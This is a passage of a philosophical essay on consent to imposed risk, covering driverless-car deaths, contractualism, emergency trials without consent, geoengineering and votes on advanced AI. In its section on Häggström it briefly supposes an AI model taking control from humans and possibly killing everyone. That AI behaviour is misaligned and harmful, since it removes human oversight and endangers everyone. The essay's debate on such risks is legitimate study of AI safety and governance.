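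To make the exchange fair, a deployer would have to give the people it endangers a real share of the benefits. Safer streets are the best benefit it can offer, because they help even people who never take a taxi. It should also avoid testing somewhere merely because the residents are poor or the rules are lax. The exchange is harder to justify during testing, when the risk is highest and the promised benefits have not yet arrived.

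### Complaints before and after the crash

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, builds on the idea behind hypothetical consent. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only because of what it does to her, so a million people's minor inconveniences don't add up to an objection that outweighs one person's death. This makes the theory attractive to bystanders, who have the most to fear from adding up harms in this way. But contractualists disagree about when people make their objections (Suikkanen 2019, *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*). On the *ex ante* view, people object beforehand and discount each possible harm by how unlikely it is. On the *ex post* view, which Scanlon originally held, they object based on what actually happened to them.

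Consider an invented city of a million pedestrians with three options for its traffic. To keep things simple, everyone faces the same risk.

| Option | Deaths a year | Each person's chance of death | Time each person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20 | 1 in 50,000 | None |
| Driverless cars at normal speed | 4 | 1 in 250,000 | None |
| Driverless cars at walking pace | 0 | 0 | 10 minutes a day |

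Judged beforehand, driverless cars at normal speed are clearly the best option. Someone with forty years left to live has about 350,000 hours to lose, so a 1 in 250,000 chance of losing them is an expected loss of 1.4 hours, compared with 7 hours under human drivers. If cars moved at walking pace, she would certainly lose about 61 hours every year. She could reasonably reject both human drivers and cars at walking pace.

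The answer changes if we judge the policy after the deaths have happened. Four people have died, and each can object that the alternative would have delayed everyone else by only ten minutes a day. No survivor has an objection nearly as strong, so the city must slow its cars to walking pace. The theory also has trouble comparing human drivers with driverless cars at normal speed. The strongest individual complaint is a death in both cases, so the theory needs an extra argument to explain why 4 deaths are better than 20. Scanlon argued that the number of deaths breaks the tie, but other philosophers dispute this.

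Most people will feel that the *ex post* view asks too much here. Critics have pointed out that it also threatens to rule out aviation and bridge building. Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other leaves 999 in 1,000 unharmed but fails completely in the rest, so about 1,000 children die. Any parent thinking only of her own child would choose the second, and Frick, who defends the *ex ante* view, thinks we should too. On the *ex post* view, the children who died would have the stronger complaint, so we would have to choose the first vaccine and leave a million children with a paralysed leg.

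The *ex ante* view has trouble with other cases. Suikkanen borrows one in which a hundred labourers are about to work a field that hides a single mine. You could clear it, but you would catch pneumonia, and the mine will do ten times as much harm to whoever hits it. On the *ex ante* view, each labourer must discount that harm to 1 per cent, his chance of suffering it, so his objection is a tenth as strong as yours and you may leave the mine there. Yet you know that one of them will be maimed, and it seems odd that his complaint should be weak merely because nobody can name him yet.

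Frick imagines a child choosing a vaccine for herself alone. If she sensibly picks the riskier one and it fails, she has no complaint about the choice. Frick sees no reason she should gain one because a million others faced the same odds and someone was bound to be unlucky. This is a good point, but it helps a company less than it may seem to, because the company chooses the risk for the pedestrian, who doesn't get to choose it as the child did.

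A more serious worry is that the *ex ante* view could approve picking a few people at random for painful medical experiments. Such a policy might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, since each person would be far more likely to benefit from the research than to suffer for it. Frick replies with what he calls a decomposition test. When a policy unfolds in stages, whoever carries it out must be able to justify each stage to each person at the time. The experiments fail this test because nobody could justify them to the people who had been picked.

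The test matters for software that companies keep monitoring and updating. Suppose all four deaths a year in our city turn out to be among 200 road workers. The total is still 16 lower than under human drivers, but each worker's chance of death is now 1 in 50, up from 1 in 50,000. Every one of them can reasonably reject the policy, even *ex ante*. Once the company knows this, it can't justify the policy by the odds that everyone seemed to face at launch. It has to keep its cars away from road crews until the cars can recognise a closure. Waymo's fault was far less deadly than this invented one, but after the June recall the company was in a similar position, because it knew which people faced a higher risk than its average showed.

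Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. People would object afterwards, both to the harm they suffered and to the risks they lived under. If principles always protected whoever stood to lose most, each of us would face a higher lifetime chance of belonging to the larger group that got less help, and we could object to that too. This seems closer to how people feel after a near miss. But the theory's verdicts depend on how much weight risk gets relative to harm. Suikkanen notes that different versions of the theory can match different verdicts, so a company that wants guidance would have to know the right answer before it could choose a version.

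A deployer who accepted the *ex ante* view would have to show that its system lowers the risk for each group of bystanders, and check again whenever it learned something new. A deployer who accepted the *ex post* view would have to be able to show an injured person that no precaution would have burdened others much less than the injury burdened her. Scanlon weakened this to require only a reasonable level of precaution, which would allow projects such as building bridges.

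Uber would fail on either view. It had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, relied on a single operator to notice what the software missed, and made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk, as people do in every city. Beforehand, any pedestrian in Tempe could have objected that Uber could avoid these dangers with little burden on anyone. Herzberg's complaint would include both that objection and her death.

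## Consent by communities and by whole societies

A taxi company can't get permission from every pedestrian in California, but the state government can allow or forbid driverless taxis on behalf of them all. Collective consent is permission that a group gives through a vote, its representatives or a consultation, and it can bind members who disagree. It seems to protect bystanders without giving each of them a veto. Whether it counts as consent is less clear, since a pedestrian who voted against the taxis still has to share the road with them.

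### Emergency trials on patients nobody can ask

An unconscious patient who is bleeding heavily can't agree to join a trial, but doctors need to test treatments on such patients to learn how to save them. Since 1996, American rules have therefore let some emergency trials enrol patients without consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the patients' lives must be in danger, and the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. Getting consent must be infeasible because the patients are too ill to give it, treatment has to begin before researchers could ask a legal representative, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. The patients must also stand to benefit themselves, and the trial must be impractical to run without the exception.

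Researchers still have to look for the patient's representative while there is time to treat the patient. If they can't find one, they must look for a relative, who may object to the patient taking part. They must tell the patient about the trial as soon as they can, and she may then leave it. Before the trial, they must also consult representatives of the community where it will take place and of the people likely to be enrolled, and publicise the plans, risks and expected benefits. Afterwards they must publicise the results.

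Consulting a community about an emergency research trial doesn't give it the power to decide whether the trial happens. The FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) states that consultation is "not the same as community consent", and that a community can't consent for its members. An ethics board must consider what people tell the researchers, but it may approve the trial over their objections if it records its reasons. It doesn't have to offer anyone a way to opt out in advance, such as wearing a bracelet.

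*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes the preparations for a trial that compared two common drugs for sedating patients before doctors insert a breathing tube. The trial enrolled 2,365 patients at six hospitals. Beforehand, the team surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms and held nine town halls, which 156 people attended. Its social media adverts got more than 1.2 million views. This work cost about $18,822 per site, and the team used what it heard to revise its documents, messages and staff training. In the survey, 92 per cent either agreed with going ahead without consent or were indifferent to it, though a surgeon could not count a patient's indifference as permission.

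The FDA hasn't set a minimum level of public approval for a trial. In *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) collected surveys from 27 trials, with 42,448 respondents. Of those asked, 86.5 per cent were willing to have the trial in their community, 73 per cent were willing to be enrolled themselves, and 58.4 per cent approved in principle of exceptions from informed consent. The comparison is rough because not every survey included every question, but people seem more willing to accept a trial in their community than to be enrolled in it themselves.

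The surveys also underrepresented some of the groups most likely to be enrolled. Black people made up 29 per cent of the American patients whose race was known, but only 17 per cent of the Americans surveyed. Men made up 66 per cent of the patients and 43 per cent of the respondents. Approval was lower in groups with more Black or male respondents, so the averages probably overstate how many of the eventual patients would have approved.

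Publicity may not reach those patients either. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports on 93 interviews with patients, or their relatives, from a trial that gave plasma to badly injured people in air ambulances. The community had supposedly heard about the trial, but none of the interviewees had heard of it beforehand or known that they could ask for an opt-out bracelet. About 90 per cent were glad of the enrolment, while 8.6 per cent would have opted out. The interviews covered only 70 of the hospital's 169 trial patients, and few were with relatives of patients who had died, so the true level of satisfaction may be lower.

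*The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* considers the worry that some researchers will consult people only for show, "lending a veneer of acceptability" to trials that the community would reject. It reasonably replies that misuse by a few researchers doesn't make consultation worthless. But consultation can't make an unethical study ethical, as *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* points out.

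A trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, seems to have been unethical in this way. Ambulances in the trial carried no blood, so paramedics gave bleeding patients either PolyHeme or salt water, without consent. In hospital, doctors could keep giving PolyHeme instead of blood for up to twelve hours, still without consent, unless someone withdrew the patient. In an open letter that the American senator Grassley (2006) forwarded to the FDA, the bioethicists Kipnis, King and Nelson argued that the exception to consent should have ended when patients reached hospital, because blood was available there and was a satisfactory treatment. They suspected that the twelve-hour period was meant to simulate battlefield conditions, in which case the patients were running a risk for the benefit of soldiers elsewhere. Ethics boards in eighteen states had approved the trial, though other boards had refused.

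A good emergency trial can proceed without consent mostly because the patient is dying, nobody can ask her, and the treatment may save her. Consulting the community is a useful check on that judgment. A company testing a driverless car can't claim the same exception by holding a few town halls, because the pedestrians it endangers don't need the test to save their lives.

### Whether obeying the law is enough

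Steel examines two arguments that researners need a community's consent. The first would require every bystander's agreement, which would give each of them a veto over nearly all research, since even a harmless trial can make it harder to park near the hospital. The second gives no individual a veto but holds that the community as a whole is entitled to decide what happens in its streets and playgrounds.

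Steel accepts that communities have this right but thinks they already exercise it through democratic government, so researchers who follow the laws of a legitimate democracy have the community's permission. A public meeting can improve the quality of that permission but is not necessary for it.

One difficulty is that governments often represent some groups badly. Sex workers, for example, may have little reason to think a health ministry represents them. Steel replies that if this removed the state's authority over research, it would also remove the state's authority over food safety, taxes and traffic, and no real government would have any authority left. He would make exceptions only for severe failures.

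It is also hard to say which community should decide. Steel gives the example of a French trial in which gay men took an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The results mattered to gay men who weren't in the trial, so perhaps gay men as a group should have had a say. But if the drug bred resistant bacteria, these could spread to anyone in France who was sexually active. An AI company that consults "the community" can likewise choose whom that includes, and could easily choose only people who expect to gain.

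Where a government clearly can't speak for the people affected, Steel compares them to an incapacitated patient with no relatives. If she could regain capacity within a few hours, doctors should wait and ask her. If she couldn't, and she will get worse in the meantime, they should do what is best for her. He would therefore let researchers test cheap reflective coatings that keep houses cool even where no legitimate body can give permission, because hardly anyone wants to suffer from heat. He is much more hesitant about research on which people's values differ.

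### Changing everyone's climate

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Nobody could opt out of the results. *Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for wanting consent to it. The first is political, because a decision that affects everybody needs some source of legitimacy. The second is moral, because imposing a serious risk on someone seems wrong unless she agrees. Collective consent addresses the political reason directly, but someone who lost the vote could still object that she never agreed to the risk.

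Wong considers three kinds of consent to geoengineering. Explicit consent, in which people actually agree, is hard to get from so many people, and those who are asked might not be choosing freely if they can't opt out. Implied consent is inferred from other behaviour. If people accept a certain level of risk from another technology, perhaps they have accepted the same level from geoengineering. But people don't apply the same values to everything they do, and a climate intervention has dangers that nobody can quantify. This approach also leaves the decision to the experts who make the inference. It would be just as doubtful to infer from someone's use of a chatbot that she accepts the risks of much more powerful AI. Hypothetical consent is perhaps the easiest to use, because nobody has to be asked. But Wong notes that it is doubtful whether it can make a decision legitimate when nobody has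 actually agreed, and that people with different ideas of a good life may not all accept the same imagined conditions for agreement.

Wong doesn't decide whether explicit consent is required, because he thinks the answer depends on what one believes about democracy. Someone who thinks decisions are legitimate only if the people affected take part in making them will want explicit consent, while someone content with elected representatives may not. Wong describes how Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer first proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research and later replaced it with political legitimacy, which requires that the decision come from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. This seems an improvement, because the rights condition protects people who lose the vote. It is also very demanding, since no existing institution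 clearly represents everyone on Earth.

### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to a taxi driver approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks his passenger, who is travelling with their two closest relatives, whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Altman was then about to release GPT-5, and Häggström fears that some such model will take control from humans and perhaps kill everyone.

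Häggström acknowledges that the cases differ. Nobody has reliable odds for an AI model, and a useful one could do far more good than saving five minutes. But eight billion people's lives are at stake rather than four people's, and the taxi driver at least asked the passengers. Overall, Häggström thinks Altman has even more reason for restraint than the driver.

A large enough benefit could justify taking the risk, though. If one of your relatives were bleeding to death and the hospital was across the canal, you might tell the driver to jump it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a somewhat similar argument for accepting up to a 2 per cent chance that AI development causes human extinction, because AI might save us from other disasters. He calls this maximum his "Faust parameter". Häggström doesn't state his own maximum, but he puts the current risk at 10 per cent or more and thinks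 companies should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's model too. If each release independently carries that risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ:

0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.503 and 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493

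If each release carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction, we would be more likely to be extinct than alive after 35 releases. Six companies that each released three models a year would reach that number in about two years. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. If the 2 per cent reflects doubt about whether this whole kind of AI is dangerous, 34 safe releases are some evidence that the next one will be safe. They are weaker evidence if the next one is much more capable, just as a surgical robot's record under old software may be a poor guide to its safety under new software. Either way, the public has to consent to the total risk, because accepting a 2 per cent risk once doesn't mean agreeing to take it 35 times.

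Häggström finds it plausible at first that Altman may not risk killing him without his informed consent. But he accepts, citing Hansson, that giving everyone a veto would stop all large projects, and concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit this case. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters understand it. He would want this even if nobody were going to die, because the companies' plans would upend jobs and transform the rest of society. In August 2025 he saw no sign of such elections or such voters.

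An ordinary election would be a poor substitute for asking a society to consent to autonomous AI. Someone who votes for a candidate because of her tax policy hasn't agreed to her AI policy. A referendum would at least let people vote on the AI policy separately.

### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute objects that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". Tens of thousands of people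 have since signed the statement. The signatories include Prince Harry and the former national security official Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

Of the two conditions, one concerns safety and the other permission. Both are needed, because scientists can't give permission on the public's behalf and a popular vote can't make a machine controllable. Under the statement, silence also counts as refusal, as it does in medicine. Companies would have to wait until the public agreed, whereas now they can go ahead until somebody stops them.

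But the statement doesn't define "strong". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in the organisers' own polling 64 per cent agreed with its position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. That is a large gap, but approval of the emergency trials ranged from 58 to 87 per cent depending on what the surveys asked. A company and its critics could probably each get the majority they wanted by asking about "AI that cures cancer" or "AI that nobody can control". For public buy-in to mean much, someone independent would have to set the question, the threshold and the list of people entitled to answer before anyone counted the replies.

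The public also needs some way to enforce a refusal. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not call for a ban or a vote. Until they exist, the public can be asked for its consent, but there is no way to stop AI development if it refuses.

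### Losers, strangers and the unborn

If everyone on Earth could vote and 60 per cent chose superintelligence, 3.2 billion people would face its dangers against their will. Hansson would not call this informed consent, because those people couldn't opt out, and he seems right about the term. People usually accept losing a vote partly because they took part as equals and partly because they can try to reverse the result next time. The second reason no longer applies if the decision might kill everyone. Requiring a two-thirds majority would help, but it would also let a minority block something that most people want.

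Voters may also misunderstand what they are voting on. In medicine, a patient's refusal is binding even if she is uninformed, but her agreement isn't. By analogy, an uninformed electorate might be able to reject a technology but not authorise it, although a majority that refuses also decides for people who wanted the technology, while a patient decides only for herself. Voters don't need to know how a neural network works, but they do need some idea of the risk, and experts disagree enormously about it. Häggström notes that the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and voters could at least learn this. Citizens' juries, in which a small group of ordinary people study an issue before advising on it, might also help. Steel regards such methods as a way to improve democratic decisions where ordinary politics works badly, but denies that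 every legitimate decision needs one.

Häggström wants regulation to begin in the United States because the leading companies are there, but about 96 per cent of humanity lives elsewhere. Americans are entitled to stop their own companies, but they can't give those companies permission to endanger people in other countries. Häggström therefore wants binding international agreements to follow soon after American regulation. Even a treaty would leave out many people, because some governments would sign on behalf of citizens who never elected them.

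Wong observes that nobody can ask future generations either. Present voters can only act for them as a proxy acts for an incapacitated patient, by considering what future people would have reason to want. That doesn't always give a clear answer. Our grandchildren might blame us for leaving them a hotter planet or a spraying programme they can't safely stop. They have a clearer interest in our not causing human extinction.

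Supporters of AI will object most strongly that waiting harms people who never agreed to wait. Steel describes how the authorities in Cambodia and Cameroon cancelled trials of a drug to prevent HIV after public controversies. Some of the activists' complaints raised real questions, such as who would care for participants who became infected, but there were also false rumours that the drug contained the virus. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that other considerations can override the need for consent to solar geoengineering.

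A rough calculation suggests that at least some delay to advanced AI would be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. If the extra year cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of today's eight billion people in expectation. The result depends on somebody using the year to make AI safer. If companies merely started the same race twelve months later, those 60 million people would die without any reduction in the risk of extinction.

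### A vote and a licence

Societies already allow dangerous products without voting on each one. A legislature creates a regulator, and the regulator checks each drug or aircraft against a standard. The table compares this with the other ways of getting permission.

| Procedure | Who decides | Can one person refuse? | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Each person affected | Yes | Whether others may act on her |
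| Community consultation | An ethics board or official, after hearing from people | Only if there is an opt-out | What people think of the plan |
| Licensing | A regulator, under a law | No | Whether a product meets the standard |
| Collective consent | Voters or their representatives | No | Whether to allow the activity at all, and how much risk to accept |

Licensing is probably enough for driverless taxis. Legislators know roughly what they are allowing, any one accident harms a limited number of people, and a regulator can withdraw permission, as California's regulator did on the freeways. If Steel is right, a taxi company that follows the rules already has the community's permission, and a referendum on every fleet would mostly add expense.

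His argument is less convincing where legislators have barely considered the activity. Medical researchers in the United States work under detailed rules that elected governments put in place, but when Häggström wrote, no federal law required an AI company to get permission before releasing a new model. A company that broke no law could say that the public hadn't forbidden the release, which is a weaker claim than saying the public had agreed to it. One could treat a legislature's failure to act as a decision to allow the release, but this is more plausible if legislators have openly debated the danger and hardly plausible if they never discussed it.

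Collective consent could also set a risk limit for a regulator to enforce. A regulator that judges each model separately might approve 35 in a row because each one's risk looks tolerable by itself. If a legislature had voted to accept a total extinction risk of, say, 0.1 per cent, the regulator could add up the risks and refuse the next licence once the total reached that limit. It would need credible risk estimates, and much of the evidence for them would come from the companies applying for the licences.
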